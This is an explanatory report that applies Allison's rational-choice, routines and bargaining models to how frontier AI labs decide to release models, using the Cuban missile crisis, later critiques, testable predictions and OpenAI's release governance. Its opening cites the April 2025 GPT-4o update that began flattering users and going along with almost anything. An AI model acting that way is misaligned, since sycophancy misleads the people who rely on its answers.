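# Organizational routines and internal bargaining in decisions to release AI models

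## What are the three explanations of an organization's decisions?

Organizational routines and internal bargaining are two explanations of why a large organization acts as it does. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), contrasts them with a third, the common assumption that a government behaves like one person choosing the best means to an end. People also make this assumption about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, but it can make those companies' decisions hard to explain. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and go along with almost anything they told it. If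 OpenAI is treated as one person, it is hard to say what that person believed about the update when it was released.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable AI models. A release makes a model available outside the lab, either to everyone or only to selected users. Labs also use models internally, often before release, which is called internal deployment. Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a set of published rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the lab requires. For example, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework may require the lab to add specific protections before anyone outside can use it. A release therefore usually involves a written procedure, several teams that carry out parts of it, and a few executives who may disagree.

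Allison numbered his three explanations Models I, II and III. This report calls them rational choice, routines and bargaining, which are plainer names and avoid confusion with AI models. He illustrates the difference with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves, on a screen, will assume rational choice by a single player with a plan to win. After several games, the watcher might notice the king's rook, the bishop and their pawns attacking repeatedly in a fixed order, and begin to suspect routines, with a loose alliance of organizations each moving its own pieces by its own rules. Or black might lose a knight and gain nothing except that the black rook becomes the main guardian of the "palace" on that side of the board. That would suggest bargaining among several players who share control of the pieces and want different things.

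Allison then applied all three explanations to one decision. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered a committee of advisers, the ExCom, which argued in secret for a week, and on October 22 he announced a naval blockade. Six days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Allison points out that this case should favor the rational-choice explanation, because a small group was deciding carefully under the threat of nuclear war. If routines and bargaining mattered even there, they probably matter in more ordinary decisions.

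### Rational choice

On this view, the analyst explains an action as the choice of the whole nation. The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of the consequences of each, and it chooses the option whose consequences it ranks highest. The analyst infers the goal from the action, assuming that the government acted as it did because the action best served that goal. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, called this method "vicarious problem solving" because the analyst works through the problem from the nation's position. It follows that when an option's drawbacks grow or its chance of success falls, the government becomes less likely to choose it.

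In Allison's rational-choice account of the blockade, the ExCom weighed six options:

- **Do nothing.** Americans had lived within range of Soviet missiles for years, so perhaps the real danger was overreaction.
- **Diplomatic pressure.** The Soviet Union could veto anything in the UN Security Council, and the missiles would become operational while the diplomats argued. Trading them for American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy would tell the allies that Washington was ready to bargain away their security.
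- **A secret approach to Fidel Castro.** Soviet troops guarded and controlled the missiles, so Castro could not have sent them home.
- **Invasion.** American soldiers would meet some 20,000 Soviet ones, with a grave risk of world war and of a matching Soviet move against Berlin.
- **A "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone.** The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and the bombs would kill Russians without warning.
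- **Blockade.** It was legally doubtful and did nothing about the missiles already on the island. But it lay between inaction and attack, it left the next step to Khrushchev, and any fight would take place in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was strongest.

In this account, the blockade appears to be the best option, and the reasoning is persuasive. Allison wrote it without commentary, to match the histories that most people had read. But it takes as given that the question came up in the middle of October, that these were the options, and that they were described correctly, although the description of the air strike was wrong.

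### Routines

In the routines explanation, the unit of analysis is an organization's output. Allison describes a government as a collection of loosely allied organizations, each handling its own part of the problem. Each follows standard operating procedures, which are rules that let hundreds of people act together without thinking through every case afresh. A practiced cluster of procedures is a program, and an organization's programs make up its repertoire. He compares leaders to a quarterback in American football, who can only choose among plays the team already knows. In 1914, Tsar Nicholas II could choose only full mobilization or none, because his army could not carry out a partial mobilization.

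If routines drive an organization's decisions, the best explanation of what it does now is what it did just before, and the best prediction of what it will do next is what it is doing now. Procedures change slowly as people learn. They change sharply only after an undeniable failure, when outsiders demand reform and new people replace some of the staff.

Allison's clearest illustration is Pearl Harbor, which he takes from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter. By December 7, 1941, Admiral Kimmel, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, and news that Japanese embassies were destroying their secret papers. The FBI had also told him that the local Japanese consul was burning his papers. The Navy still did on December 7 what it had done on the two previous days, although an analyst who assumed an honest and competent commander would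 have predicted an empty harbor and planes on patrol. The Army in the Philippines had nine hours' warning and fared no better. General MacArthur had ordered his heavy bombers to a safer airfield after the warning of November 27, but the move was still not complete when the attack came.

For Cuba, the routines explanation starts with why the photographs came on October 14 and not two weeks earlier. Much of the evidence was already somewhere in the system on September 19, when the heads of American intelligence met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Shipping analysts had noted two lumber ships with large hatches riding high in the water, which meant bulky cargo. Castro's private pilot had boasted, after a night of drinking, that Cuba had atomic weapons. On September 12 a CIA agent had seen the rear of a strategic missile. But refugee reports such as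 the one about the pilot went to a CIA office in Florida, where the staff had to sift them from a mass of false ones. The agency's file of Cuban missile reports for 1959, before the Soviet Union had sent any arms, was five inches thick. Agents' reports normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and the report of the September 12 sighting arrived on September 21, two days after the meeting.

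After the Chinese Nationalists lost an American-built U-2 spy plane over mainland China on September 9, the American committee that approved U-2 flights kept them away from western Cuba, where Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were nearly ready. The committee approved flights over the area on October 4, but the first was delayed another ten days, largely because the CIA and the Air Force each claimed the job. The dispute ended with Air Force pilots learning to fly the CIA's planes. Allison treats it as an example of routine, because the agencies had a long-standing habit of guarding their territory, but it could equally be classed as bargaining.

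Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first wanted a small, "surgical" air strike. The Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, instead planned a strike that would be certain to destroy every missile. This called for as many as 500 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) against missile sites, depots, airports and, in deference to the Navy, the artillery facing the American base at Guantanamo. Air Force planners never examined the smaller strike in detail because they classified the missiles as "mobile" and therefore thought extensive bombing was necessary. In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling one of these missiles took six days. The missiles were then reclassified as "movable", and the surgical strike became an option again.

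This is the strongest evidence in the routines account because it shows that a category in a planning document removed the option the president preferred. Safety frameworks also rely on categories. The lab decides which class a model belongs to, and that class determines much of what happens next.

Allison makes a similar argument about the Navy, with weaker evidence. The Navy had its own plan for a blockade and resented advice. When Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's command room to ask exactly how the first interception would go, Admiral George Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and shouted that it was all in there. Kennedy had also ordered the line of ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time to think, and Allison believes that the Navy left it where it was. He infers this mainly from where an American destroyer's crew boarded one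 freighter, and from a Soviet tanker that seems to have passed through the line before the first official contact. He admits that this reconstruction is somewhat speculative.

### What Allison took from the study of firms

Allison acknowledges that the routines explanation draws heavily on the work of Herbert Simon, who argued that decision-makers lack the time and information to find the best option and so settle for one that is good enough. It draws as much on the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, whose book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) applied this idea to companies.

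One explanation treats an organization's goals as minimum constraints. Members rarely maximize anything and instead try to keep several things from falling below an acceptable level. Most of their goals are to avoid some kind of trouble. The Air Force, for example, was determined to avoid a cut in its share of the military budget, so it protested against Kennedy's first budget, which gave it about 4 percent more money but a smaller percentage of the total.

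Constraints like these conflict, and organizations cope by attending to one goal at a time. The unit responsible for a problem applies the constraints it cares about, and another unit later handles a different problem by different constraints, so nobody has to reconcile the two. When no existing procedure fits, people search for something new, looking first near the symptom and then near what they already do.

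Finally, organizations avoid uncertainty, whereas a rational planner would estimate it. They negotiate stable arrangements with other organizations, such as agreed budget shares and territories, and prepare a few standard scenarios for whatever they cannot negotiate. For example, the Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots for a scenario in which they fought enemy aircraft. Allison notes that the scenario changed little during the Vietnam War, even though that war called for support of ground troops.

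Cyert and March developed this theory for businesses. They treated a large company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers who set its targets for production, sales or profit by compromise, and they wanted to predict ordinary decisions about prices and output. Allison extended the theory to governments, whose work he thought was less routine and harder to quantify. Applying it to AI labs means using it to study companies again. It may not fit them well, because the labs are young and keep rewriting their procedures. But a company that releases a new model every few months has far more chance to form habits than a committee that meets once to avert a nuclear war.

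### Bargaining

The leaders of these organizations disagree, and the routines explanation does little to account for that. The bargaining explanation treats a decision as a political outcome, which results from compromise, coalition and confusion among officials and may be something none of them intended. An official's job affects which part of a problem they see. Allison sums this up with the aphorism "Where you stand depends on where you sit," but adds that personality and old commitments modify the effect. An official's power comes from formal authority, expertise and backing, from skill in using these advantages, and from what other officials believe about the advantages and the skill.

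Bargaining over a given kind of decision also follows a regular path, which Allison called a "circuit" in 1968 and which was later called an action channel. Weapons purchases, for instance, go through the annual budget. The channel determines who is consulted, who approves and by when, so it gives some participants an advantage before anyone has argued about the substance. Deadlines have a similar effect, because they force very busy people to decide about whatever is in front of them. To explain an action, the analyst works out who took part, what each wanted and what each had to bargain with.

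On this account, the blockade began with domestic politics. Republicans were attacking Kennedy over Cuba before the November elections. In September he responded by distinguishing "defensive" Soviet weapons from "offensive" ones and promising to act if any offensive weapons appeared. The promise limited his options and made it harder for officials to bring him bad news. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected missiles and sent four telegrams about them during his honeymoon, but his deputy knew how coolly the president had received the idea and was reluctant to circulate the telegrams outside the agency. Allison's paper therefore offers two explanations for the late discovery, slow paperwork and reluctance to pass on an unwelcome message, and the evidence is consistent with both.

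Kennedy and his advisers saw different problems in the photographs. McNamara at first saw little change in the strategic balance ("a missile is a missile"). The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Kennedy, who had publicly given his word that there were no such missiles, was furious at Khrushchev's deception and wanted the air strike. In Allison's account, three men changed his mind. McNamara, whose department would have to carry out any action, proposed the blockade as a fallback and held to it. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, did not want the president to become an American Tojo, after the Japanese prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter and close adviser, joined them on the Wednesday, while Kennedy was away at a campaign engagement. When Kennedy returned, the people he trusted most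 opposed his plan, and their best argument was the Air Force's mistaken estimate.

On this view, the decision depended heavily on who took part. Allison argued that if the crisis had come eighteen months earlier, neither Robert Kennedy nor Sorensen would have been in the inner group, the military chiefs would have had more influence, and an air strike would most probably have followed. He expected routines to best explain how organizations carry out decisions, and bargaining to best explain cases with many options and strongly divided leaders. He did not ask readers to choose one explanation, and he used all three to forecast when North Vietnam would surrender.

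### What the archives corrected

Allison saw his three accounts of the blockade as a way to generate hypotheses, not test them, and he worked from memoirs, hearings, press reports and interviews. Kennedy had secretly recorded the ExCom's meetings, but most of the recordings became public only in 1996 and 1997. In the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, the book that grew out of the paper, Allison and Zelikow (1999) concede that the new evidence proved some of the original explanations incorrect and others insufficient.

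Robert Kennedy's role is the part of Allison's story that has held up worst. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, finds that on the first day he argued for an invasion and wondered whether the United States might find a pretext and "sink the Maine again or something". McNamara brought up the blockade that day, and George Ball of the State Department was the first to compare a surprise strike to Pearl Harbor. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, then became one of the blockade's leading advocates. Robert Kennedy came round to it on October 18 and argued for it passionately on the 19th, but by the 25th he was suggesting that the Air Force bomb the missile bases. The president's brother did lend weight to a coalition for the blockade, but it was larger than the one Allison describes, and he joined it late.

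Historians have corrected other details of Allison's account too. Dobbs (2008), in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis*, shows from Soviet and American records that Khrushchev had turned his missile-carrying ships around more than a day before the famous scene Allison repeats, in which Soviet ships stopped in front of the blockade on October 24. Allison also suggested that Khrushchev's main motive was probably to win concessions over Berlin. According to Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, that idea has almost disappeared because Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. Kennedy also did something close to the Jupiter trade a week later, although it is ruled out in the rational-choice account as a concession no one could make in the middle of a crisis. According to White, Kennedy sent his brother to promise the Soviet ambassador, in secret, that the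 missiles in Turkey would be removed.

One of Kennedy's remarks, however, supports the bargaining account. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein quotes him on October 16 regretting the public warning he had given in September: "Last month I should have said we don't care." What Kennedy had told his critics had narrowed his options.

The aphorism that where you stand depends on where you sit has weaker support. The 1999 edition had already weakened it to the claim that a person's seat influences his stand, "most often" strongly. Bernstein's review of that edition, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000), judged that it neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Bernstein thought that personality and general experience often matter far more than office. His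 main counterexample, according to Holland's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, According to Harvard*, was that Robert Kennedy's hawkishness had nothing to do with his being attorney general.

Something survives of it, I think it fair to hold, if "seat" means the work a person does and not the title.

White notes that Robert Kennedy had spent the previous year on Operation Mongoose, the covert campaign to bring down Castro, and had grown used to thinking about an eventual American attack on Cuba. One could have predicted his position on the first day from this daily work, but not from the office he held.

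Dobbs objects that all three explanations leave out accidents and minor characters. His best example is a U-2 that strayed over the Soviet Far East on October 27, at the most dangerous point of the crisis. The pilot strayed by accident, but his air-sampling mission to the North Pole had gone ahead despite the crisis, and an analyst who looked for routines would have expected it to.

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) also criticizes the logic of the explanations, and Stephen Krasner objected that the bargaining explanation understates the power of a president who chooses the players. Bernstein's complaint about evidence is the most practical for anyone using the theory. Holland quotes him as finding that Allison and Zelikow used the explanation to fill gaps in the record of a decision. The temptation to do this is greater with AI labs, because their leaders have left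 no comparable recordings to check the explanation against.

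## What would each explanation predict about a release, and how can it be tested?

At the end of his 1968 paper, Allison turned from explaining a past decision to forecasting a future one. American bombers were attacking North Vietnam, and he asked when its government would surrender.

According to the rational choice explanation, a nation surrenders when it would lose more by fighting on than it could still gain, so heavier bombing should bring surrender sooner. Allison granted that this prediction has some content, because nations rarely surrender while they are winning. But it gives only a broad period in which surrender should come. In all five surrenders he had examined, the government gave up some time after the balance had turned against it.

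The routines explanation attributes the delay partly to how a government learns that it is losing. It relies on reports from its own armed forces, which tend to misjudge their performance and expect the war to turn in their favor soon. Leaders directly feel only the losses that are too visible for any organization to filter out. No organization keeps a plan for surrender, because preparing one would be treason. The first peace offers will therefore probably conflict with what the troops are doing.

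In the bargaining explanation, whether a government surrenders depends on who holds power within it. Officials whose careers are tied to the war rarely conclude that it isn't worth fighting. Others, such as economic planners and intelligence experts, may have thought so from the beginning, and the government surrenders when they gain power. Allison predicted that Hanoi would give up when its leaders changed, or when effective power shifted among them, and not when the same leaders changed their minds. Bombing might hasten or delay surrender, depending on whose position it strengthened.

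North Vietnam never surrendered, and it won the war in 1975, so these forecasts were never tested. The reasoning still applies to AI labs, because holding back a finished model also means stopping something that many people have worked to complete. Suppose a lab's staff find signs that a new model is dangerous. If rational choice is right, the lab will hold the model back once release would cost more than it earns. If routines matter most, the lab will hold it back only if its launch procedure has a place for such findings, and its first attempts at restraint may be clumsy. For example, sales staff might promise customers a release date that safety staff are trying to change. If bargaining matters most, the executives who promised the launch will seldom be the ones who call it off.

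Seven predictions follow from this reasoning. Each is useful only if some observation would count against it.

### Predictions about costs and rivals

Prediction 1 applies the rational-choice view to releases. A lab delays or restricts a model when it would lose more than it gains by releasing it, so timing depends on rivals, liability and revenue. If a competitor postpones its launch, the lab loses less by waiting and should be more willing to wait. A lab that keeps to its date after such a change counts against the prediction, as does one that delays while rivals are taking its customers and waiting brings it no benefit.

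An analyst can easily make Prediction 1 fit the outcome by inventing a goal. They can say that a lab released early to win customers, or late to earn a reputation for care. To test the prediction, they have to specify beforehand what the lab stands to lose, using evidence outsiders can check, such as announced launch dates, pending lawsuits and prices.

Bendor and Hammond, in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, thought that Allison had made rational choice too easy to reject. His rational actor has full information, seems to pursue a single goal and decides only once. A more realistic actor has several goals, discounts distant benefits, has some attitude to risk and often has to guess. On this view, a release that turns out badly is not evidence against rational choice, because a lab can take a reasonable risk and still get a bad result.

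They also objected that Allison had neglected game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Two labs could be in this position if each would prefer that both spend another month on testing, but releases now because it expects the other to. Both would regret the result even though they had acted rationally.

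A rushed release is therefore not by itself evidence of bad habits or internal conflict. The criticism does not refute Prediction 1, but to test it an analyst also has to establish what the lab knew at the time and what it expected its rivals to do.

### Predictions about habits

Prediction 2 is that a lab handles a release much like the previous one, even when the model differs in kind. Allison gives an example from Army intelligence. In March 1940, General George Marshall asked for a new branch to evaluate information. By the end of 1941 the intelligence staff had grown, but mainly in existing work, and the service was still concerned almost entirely with guarding against subversion. Similarly, a lab might use a checklist written for a chatbot to test a model that can work alone for days. A new kind of test, a new reviewer or a longer schedule would be evidence against Prediction 2 if the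 lab introduced it because it had noticed the difference before anything went wrong.

Prediction 3 is that evidence with no place in the procedure does not change the decision. This applies the Vietnam argument about filtered information inside a lab. For example, a launch form may have a box for test scores but none for a tester's unease. If an informal warning like that delayed a launch, it would count against the prediction. A launch that went ahead despite the warning would support the prediction only if the warning was strong enough that a reasonable person would have acted on it. Otherwise, the lab may have considered the warning and rightly set it aside.

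Prediction 4 is that procedures change sharply only after a visible failure. A sharp reform with no such failure before it would contradict this, but a failure that leads to no reform would not, because failure could be necessary for sharp change without being enough to cause it. A company that has some mishap every few months will nearly always have had one before any reform, so the analyst needs to show that the reform addressed that particular mishap. The analyst also needs to define "sharp", and could reasonably count changes in who can stop a release or in which test results require the lab to stop it, but not the rewriting of a few paragraphs.

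Bendor and Hammond's most original criticism concerns these predictions. Allison had argued that because organizations follow simple rules, their behavior is simple, and Bendor and Hammond showed that this doesn't follow. For example, a simple rule might turn this period's number, *x*, into next period's by the formula 3.7*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and it never settles down. The sequence looks random, although each number is completely determined by the one before.

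Their example about learning is closer to office life. An official repeatedly chooses between two options, neither of which always works. The official becomes more likely to choose an option again after it succeeds and less likely after it fails. If the better option works with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, the official ends up using the better one in (1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)] of cases. With invented success rates of 80 and 60 percent, this is two-thirds. Someone who maximized the chance of success would use the better option every time, so the simple habit here produces more complicated behavior than perfect calculation does.

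An erratic series of releases therefore does not refute the routines explanation. But a large enough rulebook can account for almost anything after the fact. Bendor and Hammond compared this to judges' rulings, which are supposed to follow precedent, though someone who knows all the precedents may still be unable to say which one the judge will pick. They proposed asking whether anyone could have predicted which rule would apply. To test Prediction 2 this way, the analyst has to identify the checklist from the last launch before looking at how the lab handled the next one.

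They also objected to Allison's picture of routines as a source of blunders. Organizations can be more reliable than their members. The US Navy's Polaris missile program had several teams work independently on the same key component. If each team has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* teams succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Similarly, if three independent reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a fault in a model, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5 percent. A lab that follows its usual checklist may therefore be acting carefully. But noticing a fault does not stop a release unless the warning reaches someone who can act on it, which is the subject of Prediction 3.

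This criticism weakens prediction 4 the most. Organizations can change without a crisis when they hire from another profession. Environmental analysts who joined the US Army Corps of Engineers asked questions about water projects that were ordinary in their own field but alien to the engineers. A lab that hires biologists may likewise acquire new tests without any accident. "Only after a visible failure" is probably too strong, and a fairer test is whether failures precede most sharp changes. Predictions 2 and 3 still hold up against the criticism, as long as the analyst names the procedure in advance.

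### Predictions about jobs and power

Prediction 5 is that people's positions on a release follow their jobs. Allison thought jobs predicted positions best in decisions about budgets and purchases, and he cited a quarrel over the B-36 bomber. As expected, Admiral Radford called the plane "a bad gamble with national security", while Stuart Symington, the secretary of the Air Force, said it could destroy distant targets that might otherwise take ground armies years to reach. In a lab, we would expect the head of product to want to launch and the head of safety to want to wait. The prediction fails if people regularly argue against the interests of their own department, or if they keep the same position after moving to a job with opposite demands.

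Scholars have long doubted this claim. Hoyt (2000) lists Bendor and Hammond's article and David Welch's 1992 *International Security* review of the routines and bargaining explanations among several prominent critiques of the whole approach. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) counts Welch among the critics of the link between advisers' offices and the policies they urge, then tests the link on a large body of evidence.

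Schub studied 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower through the Carter administrations, when an American president and his advisers discussed using force abroad. He took 5,404 statements by 176 speakers from 382 documents, most of which are in the State Department's published series of diplomatic records. All the statements came from memos to the president or meetings he attended. Schub sorted 475 passages by hand into military subjects, such as the enemy's forces, and political ones, such as the enemy's resolve, and trained a program on them to classify the rest. On passages it had not trained on, the program agreed with his sorting 88 percent of the time. He measured uncertainty by counting words from a list of 96, including "possibility" and "unpredictable". He judged from the documents, without the program, whether the civilians at the Defense Department or the officials at the State Department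 had favored the more aggressive policy.

An adviser's office did predict what the adviser talked about. Advice from the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff was mainly political in 21 percent of cases, and advice from the State Department was mainly political more than twice as often. State Department officials also expressed more doubt, with words from the list making up 5.6 percent of what they said, against 5.0 percent for the other agencies. This was partly because political questions are harder to answer than military ones.

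Advisers' offices did not reliably predict what they recommended. Defense was more aggressive in 30 percent of the crises and State in 25 percent, and Schub found no real difference in the rest. That is about 18 crises against 15, too few to rule out a slight difference between the departments but enough to rule out a consistent one. In 1969, Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52s against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented.

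This suggests splitting Prediction 5 into two claims for AI labs. The first is that jobs shape what people notice and how sure they sound, so that safety staff talk about test results and open questions while product staff talk about users and dates. This is probably true. The second, that jobs also determine who wants to launch, is much less certain. Schub's explanation is that presidents choose their advisers, watch them closely in a crisis and can dismiss them, but he allows that jobs may still determine positions in calmer times or further down the hierarchy. Many releases are ordinary business, so the second claim is worth testing on them. The comparison is also imperfect, because a lab may hire safety staff partly to raise objections, whereas diplomats are not appointed mainly to oppose the use of force.

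Prediction 6 is that the outcome depends more on who holds approval rights and sets deadlines than on the evidence. It follows from the idea of an action channel. Allison added that the pace of government gives confident people an advantage, because those who hesitate lose their chance to take part and those who are unsure lose to those who are sure. Together with Schub's results, this implies that people whose job is to study dangers nobody can yet measure well will be at a disadvantage, even if no one disputes their facts.

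Testing Prediction 6 requires comparing releases that had similar evidence but different approvers or deadlines. The prediction fails if the decisions are the same anyway, or if a team with no formal power stops a launch because of its test results.

Bendor and Hammond object that this part of the theory leaves out hierarchy. A president appoints senior officials and can dismiss them, so it is unclear why he should have to bargain with them. Krasner had pressed the same point twenty years earlier in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* Bendor and Hammond found two possible reasons. Subordinates may have allies outside the administration, especially in Congress, or they may know things the president does not. Even this private knowledge need not lead to bargaining. If the president does not know what he is missing, an attempt to negotiate would alert him, so a subordinate does better by quietly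 controlling what he hears. They cite a 1975 comparison by Kohl, which found that internal politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear view of it.

A chief executive also appoints the other executives. Prediction 6 should therefore hold mainly when the chief executive is distracted or undecided, or when staff have independent backing, perhaps from the board, investors or a rival lab that would hire them. When an attentive chief executive knows what he or she wants, approval rights lower down should matter little.

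Bendor and Hammond also distinguished conflicts over goals from conflicts over beliefs. Two executives may both want a safe launch but disagree about whether the model is safe. They will then try to persuade each other with evidence, and a heated argument between them doesn't mean the lab decided by bargaining. A better sign of bargaining would be a compromise that matches nobody's reading of the evidence. Suppose the safety team says its tests need four weeks, the product team says the model is ready now, and the lab waits two weeks. Neither team's assessment supports a two-week wait, so the lab must have chosen it for another reason.

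Prediction 7 is that an organization reverses course when its people or their powers change, rather than when the same people change their minds. This applies the Hanoi forecast to a company. The prediction fails if a lab withdraws or restricts a model soon after new evidence arrives, while the same people hold the same posts.

Allison also counted changes in "effective power", so nothing could contradict his prediction if every change of mind can be redescribed as a change of influence. For example, President Kennedy gave up the air strike on Cuba within days although no one had changed office, and Allison could still attribute this to a new coalition among Kennedy's advisers. It is safer to count only changes that an outsider could date, such as an appointment, a departure, a new voting right or a new power of approval.

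The routines and bargaining predictions can be hard to tell apart. Bendor and Hammond sorted theories of policymaking into twelve types by whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether they share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Both explanations can fall into the same type, in which many imperfectly rational people have conflicting goals and incomplete information. A launch deadline is the hardest example to classify, since it can be both a routine and a bargaining tactic. A workable rule is to call it a routine if the date came from the usual calendar and nobody had to defend it, and bargaining if someone picked the date to gain an advantage or held to it over objections.

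### How one case can favor an explanation

A single release can help distinguish the explanations because it supplies more than one observation. The useful observations are likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. We learn almost nothing from the fact that a lab released its model, since all three explanations predict that labs release models, but we learn more if the lab kept its release date after its main competitor had dropped out.

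Bayes' rule shows how much more. It multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the probability of the observation if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. In an imaginary release, the three explanations start out equally likely. The lab used the same checklist as last time, and the date did not move once the lab had little to lose by delaying. All the probabilities in the table are invented to show the method.

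| Explanation | Starting probability | Same checklist as last time | Date did not move when delay became cheap | Product of the two observations | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Bargaining | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Routines | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and each explanation's updated probability is its product divided by the sum of the products, 0.82. Routines are clearly the most likely explanation. Bargaining remains possible, because an executive who had staked their reputation on the date might also have refused to move it.

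The starting probabilities affect the result less than one might expect. A reader who began with a probability of 0.6 for rational choice and 0.2 each for bargaining and routines would end with 0.19 for rational choice, 0.21 for bargaining and 0.60 for routines.

It depends more on the assumption that the two observations are independent under each explanation, which may be false. If one launch template supplied both the checklist and the date, we would already expect the fixed date after seeing the checklist, so counting both overstates the evidence. Even five signs of routine from one template are worth little more than one. In the extreme case where the second observation adds nothing, the probabilities are 0.20 for rational choice, 0.27 for bargaining and 0.53 for routines.

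The calculation also treats the explanations as rivals, although each may account for a different part of the same release. A lab might release a model because of competition, choose the date because of its calendar, and omit a safeguard because one executive outranked another. The probabilities are meaningful only if all three explanations are applied to the same narrow question, such as why the date did not move.

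### Gaps and bias in the record

Good evidence about internal bargaining was already scarce when Allison wrote. Documents seldom record who opposed whom, each participant knows only a small part of the story, and memories soon become biased. He quotes Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, as saying he would throw away the documents if he had to choose between them and a few late, partial interviews with those involved.

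What outsiders know about deliberations inside AI labs comes mostly from lawsuits, leaks, departing employees and the companies' own reviews of their mistakes. Nearly all of this material exists because something went wrong or someone was unhappy, so careful releases that nobody fought over rarely leave a public record. This can make disputes look much more common than they are. Suppose that 10 releases in 100 cause a serious dispute, and that records of the deliberations become public for half of those but for only one in twenty of the rest. A researcher would find about five disputed releases and four or five undisputed ones, and might conclude that labs fight over half of what they release. These numbers are also invented, but the bias would run in the same direction whenever disputed releases are more likely to leave a public record.

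Each kind of source may also favor a particular explanation. People who resign in protest tend to describe a struggle, which fits the bargaining explanation. A company that reviews its own failure has reason to blame a gap in its procedures rather than a person, which fits routines. Plaintiffs look for evidence that executives knew the risk and went ahead for money, which fits rational choice.

Schub faced a milder version of this problem, because some American documents remain secret and historians choose which to publish. He checked samples of the published volumes against presidential library catalogues and found that the volumes covered the relevant papers well. He also compared advisers within the same crisis, so that a crisis with unusually full records could not distort the comparison between departments.

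Outsiders have no catalogue of a lab's internal papers, but they can use the second method and compare consecutive releases by the same lab. Launch dates, published test reports and successive versions of a safety framework exist for quiet releases as well as notorious ones. Outsiders can test predictions 1, 2 and 4 largely with this material. Testing predictions 3, 5 and 6 requires knowing who said what to whom, and the lack of a known dispute before a smooth release is only weak evidence that there was none. Outsiders can test prediction 7 only in part, because they can usually date a departure or a new appointment but can seldom tell whether the people who stayed had already changed their minds.

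## Who has the power to approve or stop a release?

Most frontier labs publish rules about who decides on a release, though outsiders seldom learn who argued for or against it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists oversight and conditions for halting development among the features that labs' policies share. These rules describe the official action channel, and a test of Prediction 6 has to start with that channel.

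People involved in a release decision can have very different powers, though labs often call all of them "oversight". An adviser can only make sure that the decision-maker hears an opinion. Someone with the power to delay can hold a model until a test is finished or a safeguard works. Someone with a veto can prevent the release even if everyone else supports it.

### How a model moves through OpenAI

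Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical. For example, a model is High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

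Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group determines whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for slower studies such as laboratory trials or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections inadequate and recommend better ones. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

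The decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", so its requests for more testing delay a release only if leadership agrees to wait.

Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The rules therefore create the possibility that a member who keeps recommending delay could lose the seat within a year. When OpenAI changes the framework, the group again makes a recommendation and leadership decides. The group also lacks the two sources of bargaining power that Bendor and Hammond identified. The rules give it no outside allies, and it has little private knowledge because leadership receives the same reports.

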